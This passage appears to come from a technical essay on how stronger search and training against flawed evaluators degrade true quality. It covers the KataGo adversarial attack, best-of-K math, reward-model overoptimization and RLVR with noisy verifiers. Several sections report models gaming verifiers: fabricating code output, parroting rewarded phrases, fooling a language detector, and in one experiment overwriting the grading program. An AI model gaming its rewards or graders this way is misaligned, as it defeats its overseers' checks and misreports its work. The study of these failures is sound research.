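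The adversary gives up most of the board while setting up a trap. It places a small group of stones that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds the group with a chain that forms a closed loop. The adversary then slowly surrounds the loop from outside. A human of modest strength would notice and save the loop, often with a single simple move. For most of the game, KataGo's value network puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the adversary captures the whole loop. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on the same server, without help from a computer.

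David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like it have trouble judging groups that form a loop, which are normally very rare. The value network can therefore misjudge these groups badly and still judge the usual positions very well. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a strong program with a different kind of neural network loses to the same attack, which leaves self-play training as a likely cause. A program that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same weakness, so the weakness rarely makes it lose. KataGo has since been trained on some positions with loops, but this has only partly fixed the problem.

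Look-ahead corrects the estimate only when it reaches the capture, because KataGo scores the position at the end of each continuation with the same value network. As long as the loop is still on the board there, the network makes the same mistake, and combining thousands of these scores cannot remove an error that they all share. After the capture, the loop is gone and the position is again similar to those the network was trained on.

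More visits make this more likely. Wang and colleagues examined ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move at 1,600 visits, in games against an earlier version of the opponent. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. The fully trained opponent, however, had practised against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits, and its traps took longer to close. The capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 for the earlier version. If each turn offers five plausible moves, two more moves mean 25 times as many continuations to examine. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move, each at the last point where it could still have won. With a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

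## What does a stronger search do to the true value of the chosen option?

An artificial example shows exactly what more search does in best-of-K, a much simpler kind of search than KataGo's look-ahead. Suppose the true values of options follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evaluator adds independent noise with the same distribution.

Because true value and noise have the same variance, each accounts on average for half of any score, so an option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. The estimates have standard deviation √2, so the highest of K estimates averages √2 · M, where M is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. The chosen option's expected true value is half of that, or M/√2. For K = 10, M is 1.54 and the expected true value is about 1.1.

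A perfect evaluator would achieve M, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows for normally distributed true values. The noise therefore removes about 29% of the possible gain at every K, and the winner's true value is always half its estimate. More search still finds better options, and the gain never stops growing, but it grows slowly, reaching 1.8 at K = 100, 2.3 at K = 1,000 and 2.7 at K = 10,000.

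### One flaw in ten thousand

Now suppose one option in 10,000 is a flaw, which the evaluator scores 10 although its true value is −5. For example, a reward model might overrate answers that contain some odd phrase. These flaws raise the evaluator's average error by only 0.0015.

An ordinary option scores above 10 about once in 1.3 trillion draws, so a flaw wins practically every time the K draws include one. They include none with probability q = 0.9999ᴷ, which gives

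expected true value ≈ q · M/√2 − 5(1 − q).

At K = 1,000, q is 0.905, and the formula gives 0.905 × 2.29 − 5 × 0.095 ≈ 1.6.

| K | Chance of drawing a flaw | Average winning estimate | Expected true value, noise alone | Expected true value with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 3.0% | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 5.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
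| 10,000 | 63% | 8.3 | 2.7 | −2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 10.0 | 3.4 | −5.0 |

The expected true value peaks where the average gain from one more draw equals the average loss. Around K = 300, another draw improves the best ordinary option by about 0.22/K on average. It also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a flaw, which replaces a winner worth about 2 with one worth −5. That loss of 7 averages 0.0007 per draw, which equals 0.22/K when K is a little above 300. By about K = 4,100, the expected true value has dropped to zero, no better than picking at random. The winning estimate keeps rising throughout, so it does not reveal the decline.

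In principle, the curve would rise again after trillions of draws, once ordinary options began to outscore those whose scores the flaw inflates. No practical search would draw that many samples blindly.

### Why small tests miss the turn

At K = 100, the flaw lowers the expected true value by only 0.07. Someone who runs best-of-100 fifty times draws 5,000 options and has a 61% chance of never encountering the flaw, in which case the results would look exactly like those with noise alone. But going from 100 draws to 10,000 raises the expected true value from 1.8 to 2.7 with noise alone and lowers it from 1.7 to −2.2 with the flaw.

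*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. Best-of-K depends only on how the evaluator ranks the options, so scoring the flaw at 1,000 instead of 10 would not change the last column of the table. The winner's expected true value is a weighted average of the true values at each rank, and a larger K puts more weight on the highest ranks. With K = 64, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores.

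Suppose two evaluators have the same average true value at every rank except within the top share δ of options. The expected true values of their chosen options then differ by at most Kδ times the range of possible true values. With δ = 1/10,000 and K = 100, that is 1% of the range. A defect in the top 0.01% of scores therefore has little effect until K approaches 10,000, unless it lowers true value by a very large amount, like the flaw in the example.

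Gui and colleagues also show that testing best-of-K up to a given K cannot rule out a fall in true value at a larger K. For any measured curve, there is a possible evaluator whose curve matches it arbitrarily closely up to that K and later returns to the average true value of a randomly chosen option. To judge whether best-of-10,000 is safe, a tester needs the true values of options from about the top ten-thousandth of scores.

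### Light and heavy tails

The flaw is an extreme case of rare but very large evaluator errors. Ordinary noise can also include large errors, and the effect of more search depends on how rare they are. Kwa and colleagues proved two theorems about a chooser that accepts every option scoring above a cutoff, as the cutoff rises without limit. This resembles best-of-K with growing K, because an option needs an ever higher score to win. Both theorems assume that error and true value are independent.

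The first result applies to light-tailed error, meaning that the share of errors above x that are also above x + 1 shrinks toward zero as x grows. Normal noise meets this condition. About 14% of standard normal errors above 1 are also above 2, but only 0.9% of those above 4 are also above 5. If the error is light-tailed and true values have a finite average and no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit as the search gets stronger.

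With a sufficiently heavy-tailed error, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average of all options, so selection achieves nothing. For example, the chance of an error above x might fall only as 1/x³, in which case 97% of errors above 100 are also above 101. The theorem has three conditions:

- True value has a finite average.
- The error is "subexponential". The sum of two independent errors exceeds a very high level about twice as often as a single error does, because one huge error is nearly always responsible for a huge sum.
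- High true values are much rarer than large errors. The chance of a true value above t, multiplied by some power of t greater than one, must still become negligible compared with the chance of an error above t.

Without the last condition, a huge score might really come from a huge true value.

Suppose half of all options are worth 1 and half are worth 0. An option that scores s has an error of s − 1 if it is worth 1, and an error of s if it is worth 0. The score is evidence that the option is worth 1 only to the extent that an error of s − 1 is more likely than an error of s. When s is high, both errors lie in the tail of the error distribution, so the shape of the tail determines how strong that evidence is.

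| Score | Normal noise | Laplace noise | Power-law noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

Each entry is the chance that the chosen option is worth 1. The normal noise has a standard deviation of one, and the power-law noise has the 1/x³ tail. The Laplace noise has a scale of one, and its tail lies between the other two because each extra unit of error is less likely by the same factor. Gui and colleagues prove that these patterns hold generally when true values have an upper limit. As K grows, the chosen option's expected true value rises to the maximum under independent normal noise, rises to a plateau under Laplace noise, and falls back to the average under heavy-tailed noise.

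The peak under heavy-tailed noise can come very early. Student's t distribution has lighter tails when it has more degrees of freedom. With three degrees of freedom and options worth 0 or 1, the best K is 11, and with five it is between 22 and 24. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with up to 512 draws, t-distributed noise with six or fewer degrees of freedom always produced a clear fall in true value. With thirty, the true value was still rising at 512 draws, although in theory it must eventually fall too. Adding even a tiny share of heavy-tailed error to normal noise also guarantees that the true value eventually returns to the average, though it takes longer when the share is smaller.

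Independent error can make selection useless, but not worse on average than random choice. An option with a higher true value is always at least as likely to pass a cutoff, so the options that pass cannot be worse on average than the rest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak when too much optimization is useless for the true goal, and strong when it does harm. The fall to −5 in the running example is the strong kind. It happens because the worst options have the largest errors, and independent error could not cause it, however heavy its tails.

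### When the size of the error depends on true value

In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues give an example in which selection fails even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value. True values are again standard normal. Options worth between −1 and 1 get a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 2, and the evaluator scores all other options exactly right.

Only about three options in ten million are truly worth more than 5, but a mediocre option worth 1 can score above 5 with an error of just two standard deviations. Among options that score above 5, mediocre ones outnumber excellent ones by nearly 20,000 to one. Raising the cutoff therefore lowers the average true value of the accepted options at first, from about 0.7 with a cutoff of 1 to about 0.3 with a cutoff of 4.

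With much higher cutoffs, the average rises slowly towards 1, the top of the noisy range, because options near the top need slightly smaller errors to pass. It can't go beyond 1. The footnote gives the limit as 0, which appears to be a slip, but the conclusion holds either way. If errors of the same kind had been independent of true value, the average would have grown without limit. The result would be the same if the evaluator drew these errors afresh each time, so even random noise can defeat a search if its size depends on true value.

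If the noisiest options are bad instead of mediocre, more search does harm. Suppose good options are worth 1 and their scores have normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, while bad options are worth −1 and their scores have normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. A good option needs an error of nine standard deviations to score 10, while a bad one needs an error of 11, which is only five and a half standard deviations. Nearly every option that scores 10 is therefore bad.

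Gui and colleagues prove that with unbiased normal noise of this kind, the true value of the winner approaches that of the noisiest options as K grows. The logarithm of the chance of a very high score s contains a term −s²/2σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise at that true value, while true value first enters in a term proportional to s. At high enough scores, a difference in noise therefore outweighs any difference in true value. In one of their simulations, the true value of the best-of-K choice fell below that of a random choice. In another simulation where the winner's true value began to fall as K grew, the scores had a rank accuracy of 0.83, a measure of how well they order the options overall.

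*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) compares the highest scores among correct answers with the highest among incorrect ones. It concludes that when scores are normally distributed, sampling more answers can make the chosen one less likely to be correct if the scores of incorrect answers vary more than those of correct answers.

When the error depends on true value, a lighter-tailed error can do more harm than a heavier-tailed one, the reverse of the usual pattern. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when true value is lowest. As the cutoff rises, the average true value of the accepted options falls to zero, the lowest possible in their model, and it falls faster when the tail is lighter. If the chance of an error above m is about 1/m², the average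 true value at cutoff m is also about 1/m², and if the chance is about 1/m⁴, so is the average. A lighter tail makes large errors rarer, but in this model the options that have them also have lower true value.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also conclude that dependence does not change the outcome when true value and error are both light-tailed. But they show this only when the two are jointly normal and true value varies more than error. The footnoted example is light-tailed but not jointly normal, so their result doesn't cover it. A tester therefore needs to know how good the options with the largest errors are, in addition to the evaluator's average error and how heavy the error's tails are.

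### Measured curves

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as a stand-in for true quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. They then selected answers with the proxies and scored those answers with the gold model.

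As the search grew stronger, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. For best-of-K, a simple formula fitted the results:

gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √(log K − 1 + 1/K).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gain αd grows roughly with √(log K), as it does under independent normal noise. The loss βd² grows roughly with log K and eventually exceeds the gain. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results up to K = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to K = 60,000. That increase in K raised d only from about 2.4 to 3.2. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced the damage.

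Gao and colleagues saw that independent normal noise could not explain the fall. Under such noise, the expected gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy score (one half in the running example), so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. They attributed most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxies were trained on.

Kwa and colleagues later looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 answers from a language model. They therefore think that dependence between error and true value explains the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. But light-tailed scores do not prove that the errors are light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models in the earlier experiment might have had heavier tails.

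Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of two answers. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts and looked for the K at which each proxy's chosen answers had the highest gold score.

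The highest gain grew roughly with √(log m), where m is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log m) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gain, though log m explained almost as much (99.0%). In the theoretical model, where true values are independent and normal, m comparisons involve at most 2m answers and provide no information about any others. However strong the search, its expected gain therefore cannot exceed that of picking the best of those 2m answers, which is at most √(2 log 2m) standard deviations. Beyond some point, a stronger search adds nothing or does harm, and only more data can help.

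Both experiments used another reward model to measure true quality. When answers can be checked, researchers can measure it directly. Gui and colleagues used public data with 32 answers per prompt to problems in mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. They tested 13 reward models on each of the five tasks. In six of the 65 combinations, all in programming, the four highest-scoring answers to a prompt were correct less often than the prompt's answers overall.

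One of the six, Eurus-RM-7B, did best at K = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by K = 32. Three others reduced correctness from the start, with losses of 7.6 points for Nemotron-340B, 16.5 for Starling-7B and 17.1 for InternLM2-7B. In a separate test, four reward models chose among up to 256 answers to mathematics problems, and none showed a statistically clear fall in accuracy when given both the question and the answer. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), by contrast, reports selected cases in which accuracy fell at large K on both mathematics and general-knowledge problems.

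Whether true reward rises before it falls depends partly on how common the overrated answers are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies for the same small set of possible outputs, each of which overrates some output by as much as 0.9. The first proxy overrates poor outputs that are initially rare. As K grows under best-of-K, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10. The second proxy most overrates an output that is already common, and true reward falls from the start, much as it did for Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B on programming problems.

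An early fall in true value is relatively easy to detect because it appears even with best-of-2. The public data cannot show how the 59 other combinations would behave at K = 1,000, since a flaw that affects one answer in 10,000 would appear in only about 0.3% of sets of 32 answers.

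## What happens when a language model is trained against a faulty verifier?

When a flawed answer earns a high score during training, the model becomes more likely to write similar ones, so a mistake that was rare at first can end up in nearly every answer. Best-of-K, by contrast, leaves the model unchanged, so a flaw that affects one answer in 10,000 stays that rare no matter how many answers the model writes.

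Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to each question, and a verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it rejects it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the verifier accepts three answers out of eight, the average reward is 0.375, so before the division the accepted answers are 0.625 above average and the rejected ones are 0.375 below. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and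 the model learns nothing from that question.

Real verifiers get some verdicts wrong. Software tests may miss a bug, or a checker may reject 12/36 because the answer key lists 1/3, an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

### Random flips

Suppose a verifier accepts each wrong answer with probability FP and rejects each correct one with probability FN, whatever the answer contains. A correct answer then earns 1 − FN on average, and a wrong one earns FP. If the model is right with probability p, its average reward is FP + Jp, where

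J = 1 − FP − FN.

Subtracting this average from the expected rewards leaves J(1 − p) for a correct answer and −Jp for a wrong one. With a perfect verifier, the same subtraction leaves 1 − p and −p. Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by J. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, J is 0.7, so the signal is 70% as large as it would be with a perfect verifier.

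El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that this scaling is exact when training does not divide by the standard deviation. When it does, the amount of signal lost also depends on how hard the question is. By their formula, the verifier in the example preserves about 70% of the signal on a question the model gets right half the time, but only about 56% on one it gets right a tenth of the time.

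Rad, Filom and colleagues, in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how the share of wrong answers, w, changes as training goes on:

dw/dt = −ηJ · w^(3/2) · (1 − w)^(3/2),

where η sets the speed of training. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually die out. If J is negative, they take over, and if it is zero, the model drifts without learning. Halving a positive J doubles the training time but does not change where training ends, which Rad and colleagues summarize as "rate, not fate".

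An experiment by Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, seems to support this. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of them, so that every correct answer to those problems earned 0 and every wrong answer earned 1. With 40% of the problems reversed, J is only 0.2, but the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of test problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without reversals. With 50% reversed, J is zero, and training failed.

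The same treatment reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 to zero with 30% of the questions reversed, even though J was 0.4, twice as high as in the run where Qwen did well. The formula predicts only slower learning at that value of J.

Qwen's tolerance may also come largely from what it learned before this training. Lv and colleagues retrained it with rewards for phrases such as "First, I need to", without checking any answers, and it still peaked at 70.2%. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on MATH-500, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers still dispute the cause,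 but a high score on MATH-500 is weak evidence that a model learned much from noisy verdicts.

Other training setups lose more accuracy to random errors. Many include a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, and training settles where this pull balances the push from the rewards. Noise weakens only the push, so the model settles closer to its original behaviour. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the final accuracy is then lower, however long training lasts. In their experiments, random flips lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Qwen3-4B dropped from 52.2% to 39.5% on mathematics problems with J at 0.7, which is far milder noise than Qwen-2.5-7B tolerated. Part of the loss may come from the training method, which left out a standard limit on the size of each update. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring the limit in a short test recovered about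 6 points.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computing power closes the accuracy gap. Two small Qwen2.5 models were trained on grade-school mathematics with injected random errors, and the gap persisted even when they wrote many more answers per question. This does not refute the equation, because writing more answers is not the same as training for longer, but it suggests that extra computing power is a poor substitute for a better verifier.

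The same experiments found that wrongful rejections did damage faster than wrongful acceptances. Rad and colleagues found the opposite in programming. With J at 0.3, their model scored 14.6 when most errors were wrongful acceptances and 16.0 when most were wrongful rejections, compared with 20.8 for a clean verifier. Both kinds of error lower J equally, so neither result fits the theory perfectly.

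### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In Lv and colleagues' experiment, rewarding the model for phrases eventually led it to keep reopening questions it had already solved, so it ran out of space before giving a final answer. Unlike a randomly flipped reward, this reward depends on what the response contains, so the model could learn to earn it.

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors directly, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can always compute the true answer, so they could track each model's real accuracy throughout training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. At each step, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new questions.

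They distinguish four outcomes. In ideal training, the verifier makes practically no errors. In delayed training, true accuracy rises more slowly but reaches a similar level. On a plateau, it rises and then stalls well below that level. In a collapse, it eventually falls, sometimes almost to zero. The table gives the percentage of new questions that each trained model answered correctly on a single try. Before training, Qwen answered 20.6% correctly and OLMo answered 16.2%.

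| Error added to the verifier | Outcome | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ideal | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | Delay | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | Delay | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formatting mark | Delay | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | Plateau | 69.2 | 54.3 |
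| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Training did not always last long enough to make up for the delays. When the verifier rejected half of OLMo's correct answers at random, the model was still more than 13 points behind after 500 steps.

Training under the 10% tolerance plateaued because the model soon learned to give answers close to the correct value. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly all of the model's wrong answers as well as its correct ones. Almost every answer in a group then earned the same reward, so the advantages shrank to zero and learning stopped.

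The two keywords had such different effects because each tends to come with a different kind of answer. A model trained on the "Certainly" rule put the word in front of ordinary, mostly correct working, while one trained on the "python" rule began to write computer code, which it could not run, and then made up the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of the correct answer, 79.637. With sixteen tries per question, the "Certainly" version of Qwen solved 90.0% of the problems and the "python" version solved 4.0%, compared with 91.0% for the cleanly trained version.

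A verifier with fewer errors can do more damage. In another test, Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the correct value, either above or below it. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but true accuracy was lower than when near misses on both sides passed, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided reward steadily pushed the model towards guessing too high or too low.

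### Which flaws does training find?

To see what separates a plateau from a collapse, Egashira and colleagues repeated the keyword experiment with roughly 60 short phrases. Before each run they measured how often the untrained model used the phrase. They also measured its conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to answers containing it. A positive value means that answers with the phrase tend to be better than the model's other answers. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

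| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

A phrase that tended to appear in correct solutions became more common as those solutions did, until every answer contained it and earned a reward whether or not the answer was correct. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the model learned to repeat those instructions instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" appeared in equally poor answers but was less than half as common, and the model learned to solve the problems without using it.

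Gupta and Joshi reduce this to a single predictor, the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. The predictor is only rough. "To the result" has the largest product of the four, about 0.033, but it reduced accuracy far less than "reason step by", whose product is about −0.017. It is safer to consider the two factors separately. The sign of the advantage indicates whether the likely damage is a plateau or a collapse, and a phrase with a negative advantage also has to be common enough at the start for training to pick it up.

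A flaw must also produce reward reliably for a model to learn to exploit it. Egashira and colleagues weakened the "python" rule so that the verifier applied it to only some of the answers containing the word. When the verifier applied the rule to 80% of these answers, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps of decline. At 50%, the models did not exploit the rule, and training went almost as well as with a clean verifier.

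Gupta and Joshi attribute this to an advantage that was too small, and a short calculation shows how that can happen. An answer with made-up output is almost always wrong, so under the half-time rule it earns about 0.5 on average, while a correct answer earns 1. Early in training, when the average reward is about 0.2, the made-up answer is 0.3 above average and the correct one is 0.8 above, so training reinforces correct answers more strongly. Once the model is right more than half the time, made-up answers earn less than average, and training suppresses them. Under the full rule, made-up answers earn 1 every time, the same as correct answers.

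### Systematic errors that training does not exploit

Wrongful rejections can be systematic without being exploitable. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues' verifier rejected every answer written in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, so J was close to zero and the theory of random errors predicts almost no learning. But Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic, because their answers still had to be correct to earn a reward. A model can't get around the rejections this way if the verifier rejects every answer in some subject, so it gets no signal from that subject and learns nothing from it.

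Wrongful acceptances can also do little harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 short Python exercises. One version used the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other used about a hundred extra tests per exercise instead. Training was otherwise identical. After 400 steps, reward was 8.4 points higher with the original tests. On new exercises, scored with the extra tests, the model trained with the original tests was 0.2 points behind, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.4 points ahead to 0.7 behind.

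Both early and late in training, about 15% of the rewarded programs passed the weak tests but failed the extra ones. Zhang examined these programs and found that slightly under half were wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests.

The model had little to learn from the wrong programs. The exercise that produced the most had 55, all different, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes. Correct and wrong programs that pass get the same reward, so training favors the wrong ones only when every passing program in a group is wrong. This happened in about 12% of the groups where anything passed. Zhang trained two other small models for longer, to 800 steps, and again found no growth in the share of wrong programs.

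However, accuracy on new exercises rose by less than three points even with the stronger tests, so there was little improvement for the flaw to undo. Results may differ with larger models and longer training. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports a sudden drop in test accuracy midway through training after its developers added programming problems whose tests accepted some wrong solutions. That experiment changed the problems as well as the tests, so the tests may not be the only cause.

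### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* classifies errors by what they do to training, not by how far the score is from the truth. Its proofs cover a simplified model with one prompt, a finite list of possible answers and exact gradients. The model keeps a weight for each answer and converts the weights into probabilities. In the simplest case, where answers have no features in common, the weight of an answer grows at a rate equal to

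its probability × its advantage,

where the advantage is the answer's score minus the model's current average score. A common answer that is slightly better than average can therefore grow faster than a rare one that is excellent.

Suppose the best answer is worth 1 and has a 1% probability, a mediocre one is worth 0.8 and has a 20% probability, and all others are worth −1. The average score is −0.62. The best answer's weight grows at 0.01 × 1.62 ≈ 0.016 and the mediocre one's at 0.20 × 1.42 ≈ 0.28, over seventeen times as fast. The mediocre answer soon takes nearly all the probability, which brings the average score close to 0.8. Because the best answer is now rarer and scores only 0.2 above average, training can stall for a very long time.

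Now suppose the verifier wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1. That answer's advantage is then negative from the start, and probability moves straight to the best answer. The proof shows that this error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at first.

| Class | Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad answer scores higher than the best one | The model can end up giving the bad answer |
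| Harmful | A common bad answer gets a middling score | Training can stall around it |
| Benign | An answer gets a wrong score below the model's initial average | The answer generally does not spread |
| Benign | A very unlikely answer gets a wrong score | Training hardly changes |
| Beneficial | A common mediocre answer gets a low score | The model can reach the best answer sooner |

In the proof, an error in the verifier is harmless if the model's initial probability of giving the affected answer is below a threshold, but this threshold shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. A flaw that does no harm in a short run may therefore matter in a long one.

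An experiment on partial credit shows how training can stall around common answers with middling scores. Qwen3-1.7B had to follow two formatting instructions, such as starting its response with a verb. Only a response that followed both counted as correct, so any credit for following just one was too generous. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only responses that followed both could teach it both. When the instructions were about equally easy at first, both schemes tended to work. In some exceptions, partial credit succeeded and the stricter reward failed.

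The classification of errors is not yet a reliable way to choose a reward model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* used it to adjust the usual accuracy test so that the test no longer penalized some errors that are harmless in theory. Across 13 reward models, the adjusted test was usually better than the original at predicting which ones would improve a language model most. But its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

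### Do natural verifiers behave the same way?

Egashira and colleagues chose their errors by hand, but real verifiers have many flaws at once that nobody has listed. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi find broadly the same pattern in natural verifiers. Some AI judges accept an answer that consists only of a typical opening line. When one model was trained against such a judge, 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Against another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers. A logic checker that tested only the final labels, not the rule behind them, produced a plateau from about step 250.

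Naturally occurring wrongful rejections of correct answers mostly slow training, as the injected errors did, but they can also lower the model's final accuracy. In one study, correcting them raised it from 51.8% to 54.5%.

Wrong answer keys do not fit neatly into the category of random noise or exploitable error. When researchers replaced correct keys with the model's own wrong answers, average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. These errors depend on the question, so a model cannot trigger them by changing its style, but each wrong key rewards a mistake the model already tends to make.

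Models also differ in whether they find a flaw. In one experiment, eight models trained in an environment where they could overwrite the program that graded them, and two learned to do it. The researchers then gave six models example solutions, 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating. Two Qwen models began to cheat within 100 training steps, while Llama-3.1-8B and the others cheated little or not at all.

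The evidence for the overall pattern is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and the models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. Several central results come from a single training run or a single pairing of model and judge. The setups differ so much that Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction of the effects, not their size. They found audits of verifiers for long agentic tasks, but no studies that trained a model against one. No one has extended the theory behind J to errors that a model can learn to trigger.

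## When does shrinking value estimates correct them?

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse corrects the scores without changing the search. Before looking at any estimates, the chooser specifies a prior distribution, which describes how true values vary among options of this kind, and a model of how far estimates tend to be from true values. Bayes' rule combines these with each estimate to give a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible true value is given the estimate. The chooser then ranks the options by their posterior means. Statisticians call the procedure shrinkage because the posterior mean is lower than the estimate for most high estimates. How well it works depends on how accurately the prior describes the options and the error model describes the evaluator.

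### The normal case

Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and each estimate adds independent normal noise with variance σ². Given an estimate U, the probability of a true value V is proportional to

exp(−(V − m)²/2τ² − (U − V)²/2σ²).

The exponent is quadratic in V, so the posterior is also normal, and its mean is where the exponent peaks. Setting the derivative to zero gives (V − m)/τ² = (U − V)/σ², and solving for V gives

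posterior mean = m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (U − m).

The fraction in brackets is the shrinkage factor. It is 1/2 when the noise and the true values have the same standard deviation, and 1/10 when the noise's standard deviation is three times as large.

If all the estimates are equally noisy, they all have the same shrinkage factor, so shrinking them changes the forecast but not the ranking or the choice. In the running example without flaws, where the winner is worth half its estimate on average, halving every score makes the forecast right.

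García Rasines and Young (2022), in *Empirical Bayes and Selective Inference*, simulated this case 50,000 times, with 1,000 options each time. The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96, contained the top option's true value 33% of the time. The interval around the shrunken estimate was about 30% narrower but contained that value 95% of the time.

Unequal noise can change which action is chosen. In an example from Yudkowsky, five actions are worth 10 and their estimates have noise with a standard deviation of 2, while five others are worth −20 and their estimates have noise with a standard deviation of 100. The highest of the less noisy estimates averages about 12, and the highest of the noisier ones about 96. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate takes one of the bad actions about 90% of the time.

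A prior that matches these ten actions has a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 15, which gives a shrinkage factor of 0.98 for the accurate estimates and 0.022 for the noisy ones. An accurate estimate of 12 stays at about 12, while a noisy estimate of 96 drops to about −3. A bad action would need an estimate of around 770 to rank first, nearly eight standard deviations of the noise above its true value.

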